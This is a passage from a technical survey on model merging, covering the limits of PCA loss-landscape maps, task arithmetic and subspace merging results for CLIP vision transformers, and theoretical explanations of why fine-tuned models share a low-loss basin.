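If the entries of a add up to zero, then Ga = l²a. There are N − 1 independent vectors of this kind, so N − 1 directions all have the same eigenvalue, l². The best plane holds a share of

$$\frac{2l^2}{(N-1)\,l^2}=\frac{2}{N-1}$$

This is 29% for eight models, 11% for twenty and 4% for fifty. The result is the same for any common angle between the task vectors, not only 90 degrees, because a common angle adds the same constant to every inner product and subtracting the mean removes it.

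Jang and colleagues' fifty models nearly meet these conditions, since their task vectors had nearly equal lengths and the angles between them were nearly equal. Even the best plane would therefore account for only about 4% of the models' variance. Each model was 13.13 from the mean and would typically be 12.86 from the plane.

The plane is not unique, since any two directions are as good as any other two. Eight models could appear as an evenly spaced ring of radius l/2, but an equally correct plane puts three of them at the corners of a triangle and the other five on top of one another at the centre. Real task vectors never fit the assumptions exactly, so the computer returns one particular plane. Small differences between the models can determine which plane that is, so clusters on the map may not reflect any real grouping.

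The common start's position on the map is also misleading. If the models' displacements from the start have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, the line from the start to the mean is at right angles to every model's offset from the mean, so the start projects exactly onto the mean. On a PCA map of Jang and colleagues' models, the original CLIP model would appear at almost the same spot as the average of all fifty, although it is 17 points less accurate on ImageNet.

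For models fine-tuned on different tasks, equal lengths are only an approximation. *Task Alignment* (2026) compared the task vectors of 20 CLIP models and found them about equally aligned with their average. In a second benchmark of four vision tasks, the lengths were so uneven that the average aligned more closely with the longest ones.

One distant model can greatly raise the share of variance that the best plane captures. If eight task vectors are at right angles to each other, and seven have length 1 and the eighth has length 3, the plane captures 64% of the variance, compared with 29% if all eight had length 1. The direction towards the eighth model accounts for 57%, and the choice of second direction is still arbitrary.

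### What a random walk looks like under PCA

The 40% to 90% that Li, Xu and colleagues found for training runs looks impressive beside 29%. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a random walk, which takes each step in a random direction, can score just as highly. In the limit of many dimensions and a long walk, the share of variance along the k-th principal direction is

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

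For a random walk, the first direction explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%. Together they explain 76%, even though the path has no structure. Neighbouring points on the walk share almost all their steps, so slow drifts over the whole walk account for most of the variance.

A random walk's path also looks smooth on the map. Its position along principal direction k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, the path traces a parabola in the first two directions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed this with a 1,000-step walk in 10,000 dimensions. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found nearly the same curves and shares of variance, except that the first direction held a larger share. Adding a steady drift to a random walk would explain the difference. A smooth curve or a high share of variance in the first few directions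 is therefore not good evidence about the loss surface.

Separately fine-tuned models differ because they don't follow one another along a path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks with a pull towards a minimum. As the pull gets stronger, successive points become independent and the variance spreads evenly over the directions. The variance also spreads evenly when task vectors have equal lengths and equal angles between them. So 76% is a natural baseline for checkpoints from one long run, but 2/(N − 1) is a better one for N separate models.

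In their analysis, when the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, a long walk spreads farthest in the directions with the least curvature, so these directions dominate the PCA. If fine-tuned models also differ most in the directions where the loss changes least, a PCA plane will tend to look flatter than the space around it.

### The plotted loss and the real loss

Moving a model onto the plane changes its weights, and so its loss. In a perfectly round bowl centred on the mean, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the centre, so the projection keeps the same share of the average rise in loss as it does of the variance. For eight task vectors of equal length at equal angles to each other, the map would show a real basin but place the models, on average, at only 29% of their true height above its floor. On a less regular surface, the map could understate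 or overstate the models' loss.

Ding and colleagues measured the error on the training paths of two ResNets. They took the logarithm of the ratio between each checkpoint's real loss and its plotted loss, squared it, and averaged over the run:

| Network and dataset | Random directions | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 77.42 | 35.88 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 424.54 | 41.80 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 4.51 | 0.82 |
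| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 38.51 | 4.72 |

PCA did better every time, but even its best score, 0.82, means the plotted loss was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.5. A score of 41.80 corresponds to a factor of more than 600. Part of the error may come from a mistake in the paper's formula, which multiplies a checkpoint's distance from the centre by the length of the centre's weight vector. This would usually place the checkpoint too far out.

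In *Neuro-Visualizer*, Elhamod and Karpatne (2024) tested a small network for a physics problem. On a PCA plane through the final model, the plotted loss differed from the real loss by an average of 168%. For another network, the contours made the loss appear to rise during training when it was actually falling.

### Curved maps and other alternatives

One remedy is to replace the flat plane with a curved surface that passes close to all the models. Elhamod and Karpatne did this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The encoder turns a model's weights into two coordinates, and the decoder turns any pair of coordinates into a full set of weights. The curved surface reduced the average error in the loss from 168% to about 1%.

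*GlobScope* (Mustaq and Tricoche, 2026) extends the approach to checkpoints from several runs, so one map can show several minima. It also includes a merge tree, which records the loss level at which the low-loss regions around different minima connect. The reconstruction error was 0.000007, compared with 0.004 for kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA.

The method does not yet work at the size of ViT-Base. The supplement to *GlobScope* reports that the autoencoder needs about 256 weights for every weight in the mapped network. The largest network it handled had 4.9 million weights, and mapping it took about 19 GB of graphics memory. By the same arithmetic, ViT-Base would need about 350 GB. Mustaq and Tricoche say they are still working on mapping a vision transformer with roughly ten million weights.

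A curved map is also less useful for deciding whether models can be averaged. A short, low-loss route between two minima on the map may be a curved path in parameter space, and separately trained networks are often connected by curved low-loss paths even when averaging them fails.

Liu (2026), in *Loss landscape visualization 1*, still uses the PCA plane to lay out a training path, but measures the loss on small planes through the real checkpoints and blends the results. The map stays accurate near the path, but each height can combine the losses of several networks. *LossLens* (2024) draws each model as a point in a graph, positions the points by the models' CKA similarity, and maps the loss around each model separately instead of making one continuous map. Geniesse, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Loss Functions as Topological Landscape Profiles*, also look for an alternative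 to maps that sample only one or two directions.

### What a PCA figure should report

For large vision transformers, PCA is still the practical way to put many models on one map. Four additions would let readers judge what such a map is worth:

1. The share of the variance along each of the two directions, with 2/(N − 1) for comparison.
2. The distance of each model from the plane, next to its distance from the mean. The squared distance from the plane is G_ii minus the squares of the model's two map coordinates, so this requires no further tests of the networks.
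3. The real loss of each model, next to the loss at its position on the map. Coloring each marker by the real loss would make disagreements easy to see.
4. The loss barriers along the straight lines between the models in the full parameter space.

Measuring the barriers takes extra computation, but less than the map. Eight models form 28 pairs, so testing nine points between the models in each pair, plus the eight models themselves, means evaluating 260 networks. A 25 × 25 grid requires 625.

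Even with all four additions, a low region on the plane doesn't show whether the loss is also low in other directions. Eight models can differ in seven directions, and the map shows only two of them. Testing random mixtures of the models would cover all seven. But ViT-Base has 86 million directions, and to test the rest, researchers have to leave the models' convex hull, as Jang and colleagues did with random noise.

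## What the maps show for models fine-tuned on different tasks

Models fine-tuned on one task can share a basin because they can all be evaluated with the same loss. A model fine-tuned on traffic signs and another fine-tuned on textures have no common loss, so anyone who says they share a basin has to specify which task's loss defines it. Lu and colleagues claim that eight CLIP models fine-tuned on different tasks share a basin, and they support this with PCA maps. Their accuracy results provide a check on the claim.

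### Eight tasks and task arithmetic

The eight models come from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Starting from the same CLIP weights, they fine-tuned one model, here called a specialist, for each of eight datasets:

- Cars: 196 models of car
- DTD: 47 kinds of texture
- EuroSAT: land use in satellite images
- GTSRB: 43 German traffic signs
- MNIST: handwritten digits
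- RESISC45: 45 kinds of scene photographed from above
- SUN397: 397 kinds of everyday scene
- SVHN: house numbers from Google Street View

Each dataset has a fixed classification head made from its class names, so fine-tuning changes only the image encoder. After merging the encoders, researchers attach the head for the task they are testing. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) notes that this choice of head is the only task information used in the test. The merged model therefore never has to distinguish road signs from textures.

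Ilharco and colleagues merged the specialists by adding their task vectors τ₁, …, τ_T to the common start θ₀, a method they call task arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tau_t$$

Setting λ = 1/T gives the plain weight average, while λ = 1 adds every task vector at full strength. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ using held-out images. Models merged from two specialists kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and the best model merged from all eight kept 91.2%.

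A merged model has a separate loss L_t on each task, and the joint loss is their mean:

$$J(\theta)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(\theta)$$

A specialist normally has a low loss on its own task and a high joint loss, so whether it lies in a low-loss basin can depend on which loss the map shows.

### The assumption and the maps

Lu and colleagues assume that, for each task's loss, all the fine-tuned models lie in a "single low-change-in-loss basin" with the model fine-tuned on that task. They infer that a continuous path through the basin connects the models. Their merging method replaces this path with a straight line, so it also relies on the loss changing little along straight lines.

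To support the assumption, they ran PCA on the parameter vectors of the eight ViT-B/16 specialists and plotted the loss around the mean for four of the tasks. They report a basin around the fine-tuned model on each map and high barriers between the minima of different tasks. They call this "qualitatively consistent" with the assumption.

In the supplement to the conference version, *Model Merging on Loss Landscapes*, each map's color scale shows the logarithm of the loss. The table converts the ends of each scale back to losses, assuming the logarithms are natural. The table also gives the accuracy at the center of the map, where the model is the plain average of all eight specialists.

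| Task mapped | Lowest loss on scale | Highest loss on scale | Accuracy at the centre | Specialist's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD | 2.2 | 4.3 | 50.4% | 82.2% |
| EuroSAT | 0.86 | 2.9 | 76.0% | 99.9% |
| GTSRB | 0.14 | 5.0 | 59.9% | 99.2% |
| SUN397 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 67.7% | 78.5% |

Over all eight tasks, the average scores 71.0% and the specialists 92.9%.

### Is this one basin?

The high barriers between minima may still be consistent with a single basin, because each map plots the loss on only one task. Only one of the marked models was fine-tuned on that task. High loss near the other seven could be the upper slope of one large basin, with the mapped task's model at the bottom, rather than a ridge between two basins.

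This reading fits the mathematics that Lu and colleagues use. They approximate each task's loss around its specialist θ_t by

$$L_t(\theta)\approx L_t(\theta_t)+\tfrac12(\theta-\theta_t)^{\top}H_t(\theta-\theta_t)$$

where the matrix H_t holds the curvatures of the loss and none of them is negative. A surface of this shape has no ridges, so it is a basin in Juneja and colleagues' sense.

The assumption fails if a basin has to be flat. FusionBench's *CLIP-ViT Models for Open Vocabulary Image Classification*, part of the documentation for a model-merging library, tests retrained versions of the specialists on one another's tasks. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign specialist scores 99.0% and the other seven score between 27.6% and 44.8%. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, because the model gave the correct class a probability of at most one half. Those seven models misclassify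 at least 55.2% of the images, so their average GTSRB loss is at least 0.38. Any path from the traffic-sign specialist to one of them, straight or curved, ends at a loss at least that high, so no path can keep the loss low and nearly constant.

The average of the eight specialists also indicates that they don't all lie in one flat, convex, low-loss region for GTSRB. If they did, their average would normally have a low loss. But it misclassifies 40% of the signs, so its loss is 0.28 or more, at least twice the lowest value on the map's color scale.

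The maps can't be used to determine whether the surface between the specialists is a bowl or has ridges, because the specialists generally do not lie on the PCA plane. On the DTD map, for example, the lowest loss is about 2.2, compared with 3.85 for guessing evenly among the 47 textures. For a specialist with 82.2% accuracy to have a loss of 2.2, its loss on mistakes would have to average about 12, even if its loss on correct answers were zero. It would have to give the correct texture a probability of about four in a million. The specialist's real loss is almost certainly much lower, and the plane seems to miss most of the direction in which DTD training moved the weights. A region of this map can therefore be flat without having low loss.

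### A poor average without a barrier

The average of two models fine-tuned on different tasks can perform poorly on the first task even if no ridge in the loss separates the models. The second model has a high loss on the first task, so the loss on that task can rise steadily from the first model to the second.

Take two tasks and a plane where the common start is (0, 0), task 1's specialist A is (1, 0), and task 2's specialist B is (0, 1). Suppose the losses are

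$$L_1=0.1+1.6(1-x)^2+0.4y^2,\qquad L_2=0.1+1.6(1-y)^2+0.4x^2$$

Moving along x mostly helps task 1 and slightly harms task 2, and moving along y does the reverse. The table shows points on the straight line from A to B.

| λ | Task 1 loss | Task 1 interpolated | Task 2 loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.60 | 1.225 | 0.725 |
| 0.5 (average) | 0.60 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
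| 0.75 | 1.225 | 1.60 | 0.225 | 0.725 |
| 1 (B) | 2.10 | 2.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

On each task, the averaged model has six times the loss of that task's specialist. But neither task has a barrier, because its loss never rises above the linear interpolation between its values at the two endpoints. The joint loss is lowest at the average. If task 1's losses had been 0.10, 1.5, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.1, there would have been a barrier of 1.4.

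The joint loss can hide a barrier on one task. If task 1's loss is 0.3 above its interpolated value at some point and task 2's is 0.5 below, the joint loss is below its own interpolated value there. A test for a shared basin therefore has to measure each task's loss separately.

The example also has a better merged model away from the line. At (0.8, 0.8), the loss is 0.42 on both tasks. If "low" means below 0.5, then A is only in task 1's low region and B is only in task 2's. Their average is in neither region, while (0.8, 0.8) is in both. Lu and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar drawing, in which the tasks have different minima but overlapping basins. Assuming only that the basins overlap is weaker and more plausible than their formal assumption, because the specialists need not lie in the overlap.

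### What the real averages show

We can use FusionBench's cross-task results to test roughly for a barrier at the average of all eight specialists. For each task, we take the specialists' mean accuracy as the interpolated value. If there were a large barrier, we would expect the averaged model to score below that mean.

| Task | Specialist | Best of the other seven | Mean of all eight | Weight average | Original CLIP |
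|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 78.9% | 62.2% | 61.0% | 68.7% | 65.5% |
| Cars | 85.9% | 59.2% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 64.6% |
| RESISC45 | 96.6% | 60.8% | 52.8% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| EuroSAT | 99.0% | 65.7% | 44.9% | 83.2% | 54.1% |
| SVHN | 97.6% | 65.0% | 52.2% | 74.9% | 51.9% |
| GTSRB | 99.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 62.5% | 43.4% |
| MNIST | 99.7% | 90.0% | 70.9% | 93.7% | 51.7% |
| DTD | 82.3% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 51.1% | 44.9% |

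On every task, the averaged model beats the mean accuracy by 8 to 38 percentage points, and also beats the original CLIP model and the seven specialists fine-tuned on other tasks. This is good evidence that the averaged model is not on top of a ridge, and it is consistent with a bowl for each task. But these results measure accuracy at only one point, so there could still be ridges between the averaged model and individual specialists.

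Accuracy can also improve while loss gets worse. In FusionBench's test results for ViT-B/32, raising λ from 0.125 (the plain average) to 0.3 (task arithmetic) increases mean accuracy from 66.5% to 68.0%, but also increases the joint loss from 1.12 to 1.18. The loss falls on SVHN, MNIST and GTSRB and rises on the other five tasks. Ilharco and colleagues found that most task vectors are nearly perpendicular, with the largest exceptions among these three tasks, which all involve recognizing digits. Adding their vectors may therefore strengthen changes that all three tasks can use.

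### Where the better merged models lie

The plain average gives each task vector only an eighth of its full strength. Increasing λ helps until the harm that the task vectors do to one another's tasks outweighs the benefit. In the two-task example, the terms with a coefficient of 0.4 represent this interference. With tuned values of λ, *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) reports 75.5% for ViT-B/16, and *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* reports 75.2%.

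Subspace merging reduces interference between the tasks' changes before adding them. TSV-M, the method that Lu and colleagues use for comparison, works on one weight matrix at a time. It uses singular value decomposition to split each task's change to the matrix into simple patterns, each linking one direction in the layer's input to one in its output. It keeps the strongest patterns from every task (32 per task in the main experiment), adjusts them so that patterns from different tasks are perpendicular, adds them, and multiplies the sum by a number α.

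Lu and colleagues' own method, EpiMer, uses the same patterns but also takes the curvature of each task's loss into account. The idea is to let each task have more say in the directions where its loss is most sensitive. If the losses are quadratic, the best merged displacement from the common start for equally weighted tasks is

$$\delta=\Big(\sum_t H_t\Big)^{-1}\sum_t H_t\,\tau_t$$

In the two-task example, the curvature along x is 3.2 for task 1 and 0.8 for task 2. The formula gives x = (3.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0)/(3.2 + 0.8) = 0.8, and likewise y = 0.8. The joint loss is lowest at this point, (0.8, 0.8).

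For a real network, the full matrices H_t are far too large to compute. EpiMer instead estimates the curvature of each individual weight from squared gradients, then uses these estimates to compute the curvature along the chosen patterns. It also multiplies the formula's result by αT, because averaging patterns that each belong to one task would shrink them too much. The table gives the mean accuracy over the eight tasks for ViT-B/16.

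| α | TSV-M | EpiMer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68.8% | 66.6% |
| 0.3 | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| 0.4 | 79.2% | 77.1% |
| 0.5 | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| 0.7 | 85.7% | 84.6% |
| 1.0 | 86.5% | 87.0% |

Both methods do best at the largest α tested, so an even larger one might do better. At α = 0.2, both are worse than the plain average's 71.0%, so choosing patterns and weighting them by curvature is not enough by itself. The gain comes from being able to add the tasks' changes at nearly full strength with less interference.

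Curvature contributes only half a percentage point to the final result. Using it without the subspace lowered overall accuracy. Fisher averaging, which weights each parameter separately by its estimated curvature, scored 62.5%. Accuracy rose to 82.4% on Cars but fell to 40.8% on GTSRB, slightly below the original CLIP model. One likely reason is that a specialist with almost no errors has very small gradients, so the method gives its task little weight. The result also depends on the implementation, since Fisher averaging beat the plain average in FusionBench's tests, 74.2% to 72.3%.

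These results suggest that the best joint low-loss points lie well outside the specialists' convex hull, which contains only mixtures whose weights add up to one. At α = 1, each of the eight tasks contributes at about full strength. The PCA maps cannot show such points properly. If the task vectors had equal lengths and equal angles between them, the original CLIP model, the plain average and the full sum of the task vectors would all appear at the centre of the map.

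The best merged models still fall short of the specialists on some tasks. EpiMer reaches 97.7% on EuroSAT and 94.4% on GTSRB, but 72.2% on DTD and 71.0% on SUN397, respectively 10 and 7.5 points below the specialists. The gap is smaller for larger networks. Crisostomi reports that TSV-M keeps 97% of the specialists' accuracy on ViT-L/14.

A single model can do better than this if it is trained on all eight tasks together. FusionBench lists such models with scores of 88.6% for ViT-B/32 and 92.4% for ViT-L/14, each less than two points below the specialists. Some weights therefore have low loss on all eight tasks, but this does not show that a straight low-loss line connects them to any specialist.

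### Maps through the common start

Other researchers have mapped merged vision transformers on planes that avoid the projection problem. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues used the plane

$$\theta(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2$$

which contains the common start at (0, 0), the specialists at (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average at (½, ½), and the full sum at (1, 1). Instead of the loss, they plotted how often adding the second task vector changes the model's predictions on the first task's images, plus the same rate with the tasks exchanged. They call a model weight-disentangled if each task vector affects only its own task's images. In the two-task example, this would mean replacing both coefficients of 0.4 with zero, and the full sum would then be as good as each specialist on its own task.

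For ViT-B/32, predictions changed little in a small region around the common starting point, and much more once both coefficients exceeded 1. This explains why task arithmetic usually works best with λ below 1. However, loss can still be high where few predictions change, because the merged model may be repeating a specialist's mistakes.

In *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Jung and Baik (2025) plotted the joint loss itself on planes of this kind for two pairs of tasks, EuroSAT with SUN397 and DTD with MNIST, again with ViT-B/32. They then repeated the maps with the other six task vectors added at fixed strengths, still changing only two coefficients and measuring only those two tasks. The low-loss region shrank in every case. A region that looks wide when two task vectors are merged can therefore be much narrower when all eight are.

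The region shrank less when the specialists were trained with sharpness-aware minimization. For ViT-B/16, this training raised the accuracy of tuned task arithmetic from 73.4% to 76.8%, but the plain average improved only from 71.6% to 71.8%. A drawback of the maps with eight task vectors is that the plane generally contains neither the common start nor any specialist, because the other six vectors stay fixed.

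The loss can also depend on the method used to merge the same two models. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) merged ViT-B/16 specialists for two satellite-image datasets, RESISC45 and FMoW, and measured the loss at different strengths of the merged task vector. The range of strengths with low loss was wider for TIES, which discards small weight changes and resolves conflicts between their signs, than for plain task arithmetic. At best, TIES kept 88.0% of the specialists' accuracy and task arithmetic kept 85.9%. Both figures are well below the 98.9% that Ilharco and colleagues averaged over their pairs, so even two tasks do not always merge easily.

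*Task Arithmetic in Trust Region* (2025) builds its map from the parts of a task vector that point along the loss gradient, against it and at right angles to it. The map shows which parts of the change made by fine-tuning help or harm a task. But it has the same weakness as a PCA map, because the original CLIP model, which all the specialists started from, may lie off the plane and appears only as a projection.

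## Why fine-tuned models would stay in one basin

A shared labelling of units removes one obstacle to averaging, but the loss could still rise at weights between those of the fine-tuned models. Researchers have tried to explain why it usually doesn't by studying the shape of the loss surface, how a network's outputs and internal features depend on its weights, and how weight averages compare with output ensembles. A full explanation must also account for averages that outperform the models they came from, since the absence of a loss barrier doesn't guarantee this improvement.

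### Short moves in a bowl

The simplest explanation is that pretraining leaves the network in a region where the loss curves upwards, and fine-tuning moves the weights too little to leave it. If the region is convex, the line between two fine-tuned models stays inside it, so the loss along that line can have no barrier.

Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic. Let A and B be two fine-tuned models, m their midpoint and Δ = A − B. Let g be the slope of the loss at m, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's curvatures. The models lie at m + ½Δ and m − ½Δ, so

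$$L(A)=L(m)+\tfrac12 g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac18\Delta^{\top}H\Delta,\qquad L(B)=L(m)-\tfrac12 g\cdot\Delta+\tfrac18\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

Adding the two equations cancels the slope and gives the loss of the weight average:

$$L(m)=\tfrac12\big[L(A)+L(B)\big]-\tfrac18\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

Suppose A has a loss of 0.40 and B a loss of 0.44. The models differ by 2 along one principal axis of the bowl, where the curvature is 0.1, and by 20 along another, where the curvature is 0.0002. Then ΔᵀHΔ = 0.1 × 4 + 0.0002 × 400 = 0.48, and the averaged model has a loss of 0.42 − 0.48/8 = 0.36, lower than that of either model. Five-sixths of the 0.06 reduction comes from the first axis, even though the models differ less along it.

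Choi and Kim (2026), in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning*, extend the formula to any number of models with shares wᵢ that add up to one. If the bowl has curvature κⱼ along its principal axis uⱼ, then

$$\sum_i w_iL(\theta_i)-L\Big(\sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big)=\tfrac12\sum_j \kappa_j\,\mathrm{Var}_w(u_j\cdot\theta_i)$$

The gain from averaging is half the sum, over all axes, of the models' variance along each axis times the curvature there. Averaging therefore gives no gain when the models differ only in flat directions.

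Real loss surfaces are not quadratic, but a similar formula holds for any smooth loss. Let d be the distance between A and B, and let κ(t) be the curvature along the line at the point (1 − t)A + tB. Integrating the curvature twice gives

$$L\big((1-\lambda)A+\lambda B\big)-\big[(1-\lambda)L(A)+\lambda L(B)\big]=-d^2\int_0^1 w_\lambda(t)\,\kappa(t)\,dt$$

where w_λ(t) is the smaller of (1 − λ)t and λ(1 − t). This weight is never negative, so the left side can be positive only if κ is negative somewhere on the line. A barrier therefore requires downward curvature. Since the area under w_λ is at most ⅛, a barrier of height b requires a curvature of −8b/d² or lower at some point.

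Short moves help because, in this formula, the highest possible barrier for a given downward curvature grows with the square of the distance between the models. When trained on photographs, Neyshabur and colleagues' random-start ResNets ended just over four times as far apart as their fine-tuned ones, so the same downward curvature could produce a barrier 18 times as high between the random-start models. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an error bound that also tightens as the models get closer, and uses it to explain why a shared starting point matters.

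The bound depends on curvature as well as distance. Two of the fifty CLIP models that Jang and colleagues fine-tuned are typically about 18.8 apart. At that distance, a barrier of 0.1 would need a curvature of only −0.0023 at some point on the line between them, which their closeness doesn't rule out. Kwok and colleagues found that distance poorly predicted the barriers between fine-tuned vision transformers, so differences in curvature probably matter a great deal.

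Choi and Kim checked for barriers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images. They divided 136 training tasks into four groups and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each group. The loss never rose above its interpolated value on the six lines between copies or the four lines joining the copies to their average. This agrees with the bowl explanation, although the loss along a line without a barrier can still curve downwards in places.

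### What the bowl leaves unexplained

The quadratic formula describes behavior within a basin, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuned models stay in one. Choi and Kim assume this rather than explain it. They call a starting checkpoint "merge-ready" if the models fine-tuned from it remain in a connected low-loss region.

*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) calls it a "theorem" that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share its basin, even when their tasks differ. It credits the theorem to Neyshabur and colleagues, whose evidence was measurements on particular networks. It then assumes that the basin is roughly convex and deduces that there is no barrier between the models. The argument gives no independent reason to expect a shared basin.

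*Task Vector Descent* (2026) gives a more useful explanation, based on Frankle and colleagues' finding that a shared early phase of training can remove the barrier between two copies of a network. Fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model have shared a very long phase of training and differ only by comparatively small final updates. The paper adds that this does not guarantee that any two fine-tuned models can be merged safely, and it does not explain what changes in a network during the shared phase.

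### Networks that are linear in their weights

A stronger explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network's outputs respond to them almost linearly. Near the common start θ₀, the outputs are then

$$f(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+J(x)\,(\theta-\theta_0)$$

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the weights, measured at θ₀. The network can still be a highly nonlinear function of the image x. Only its dependence on the weights has to be linear.

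Putting a mixture of A and B into this equation gives

$$f\big(x;(1-\lambda)A+\lambda B\big)=(1-\lambda)f(x;A)+\lambda f(x;B)$$

so the weight average produces exactly the same scores as the output ensemble. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so on every image

$$\ell\big((1-\lambda)f(x;A)+\lambda f(x;B),\,y\big)\le(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f(x;A),y\big)+\lambda\,\ell\big(f(x;B),y\big)$$

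Averaging over the images shows that the mixed model's loss is at most the interpolated loss, so there is no barrier. The proof requires only that A and B are tested on the same images and labels, so they can have been trained on different tasks.

Linearity can also make the average better than both models. In an example with two images and two classes, each image's margin is the correct class's score minus the other class's score.

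| Model | Margin on image 1 | Margin on image 2 | Mean loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 0.68 | 50% |
| B | −1 | 3 | 0.68 | 50% |
| Weight average | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 100% |

Each model is confidently right on one image and mildly wrong on the other. The average is right on both because the models make different mistakes. Averaging would change nothing if their scores were identical.

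Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested whether CLIP models behave this way. They fine-tuned vision transformers normally on the eight tasks used by Ilharco and colleagues, then put the resulting task vectors into the linear approximation above. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear range, the approximation would have classified images about as well as the fine-tuned network. It was clearly less accurate at all three model sizes.

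They also merged all eight task vectors, choosing the best scaling separately for each method. The table gives mean accuracy over the eight tasks.

| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 48.4% | 55.2% | 64.4% |
| Ordinary task vectors, real network | 71.4% | 75.5% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary task vectors, linear approximation | 57.1% | 65.0% | 75.2% |
| Task vectors trained in the linear approximation | 76.5% | 81.3% | 88.5% |

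Using the ordinary task vectors in the linear approximation lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 percentage points, so the merged models also depend on nonlinear effects. Yet the linear models kept more of their single-task accuracy after merging. For ViT-B/32, they kept 81.9%, compared with 76.5% for the nonlinear models. Dividing the merged accuracy by the share kept suggests that the linearized ViT-B/32 models averaged only about 70% accuracy on their own tasks, but this estimate is rough because the share is an average of eight separate ratios.

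The last row comes from training the linear approximation itself, which recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy and produced the best merged models. So linearity makes merging easier, as we would expect from the proof, but ordinary fine-tuning is not linear enough to explain why merging works. The eight tasks do not include ImageNet, so the models in a soup could depart from linearity by a different amount.

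More recent work studies when the approximation improves. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and proves a bound on how much the fine-tuned model's outputs can then differ from those of its linear version. Conventional fine-tuning doesn't use this penalty, so the result supports the modified procedure more than it explains the usual one. Parts of a network can also be closer to linear than the whole. According to *Fine-Tuning Linear Layers Only Is a Simple yet Effective Way* (2024), training only the linear layers keeps the attention modules in a linear range, which improves merging.

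### Features that mix linearly

The proof that there is no barrier uses linearity only along the line between the two models. It doesn't require a linear approximation made at the common start to describe either model well, so a weaker property could be enough to rule out a barrier.

*Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined features, the values that each layer passes to the next, in pairs of networks with no loss barrier between them. The pairs came either from splitting one training run or from reordering the units of separately trained networks. In nearly every layer, mixing the two networks' weights produced features that pointed in the same direction as a mixture of the two networks' own features. Pairs with a barrier did not show this pattern.

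Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found a stronger version in models fine-tuned from a common start, including models fine-tuned on different tasks. Let f^(ℓ)(θ) be the features in layer ℓ. Two models have cross-task linearity if, in every layer and for every λ from 0 to 1,

$$f^{(\ell)}\big((1-\lambda)A+\lambda B\big)\approx(1-\lambda)f^{(\ell)}(A)+\lambda f^{(\ell)}(B)$$

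The lengths of the two sides must match as well as their directions.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues tested this on CLIP's ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. For each test image, they compared the features of the weight-averaged model with the average of the individual models' features. In the last seven of the network's twelve layers, the two had nearly the same direction and length. The weight-averaged model's features differed much more from those of any individual model, so the match was not just because the models all had the same features. Across groups of three ImageNet models, the accuracy of the weight average was correlated with that of the output ensemble.

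For models fine-tuned on different tasks, they compared the sum of two scaled task vectors with the average of two models that each used one of those task vectors at twice the strength:

$$f^{(\ell)}\big(\theta_0+\lambda(\tau_1+\tau_2)\big)\approx\tfrac12 f^{(\ell)}(\theta_0+2\lambda\tau_1)+\tfrac12 f^{(\ell)}(\theta_0+2\lambda\tau_2)$$

This also held closely in the later layers, but the test used task vectors at well below full strength, where linearity is easier to achieve.

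In a further experiment, Zhou, Chen and colleagues averaged the features of two ViT-B/32 specialists after the ninth layer and fed the result into the remaining layers of the original CLIP model. The combined network performed well on both specialists' tasks. When they used only one specialist's features, it performed well only on that specialist's task.

If the averaged model's last-layer features nearly match the average of the original models' features, its outputs are close to the ensemble's, and the convexity argument for linear networks rules out a large barrier. Zhou, Chen and colleagues prove this for models with equal loss when the match is exact. Their proof doesn't require a match in earlier layers, though that match shows where the agreement in the last layer comes from.

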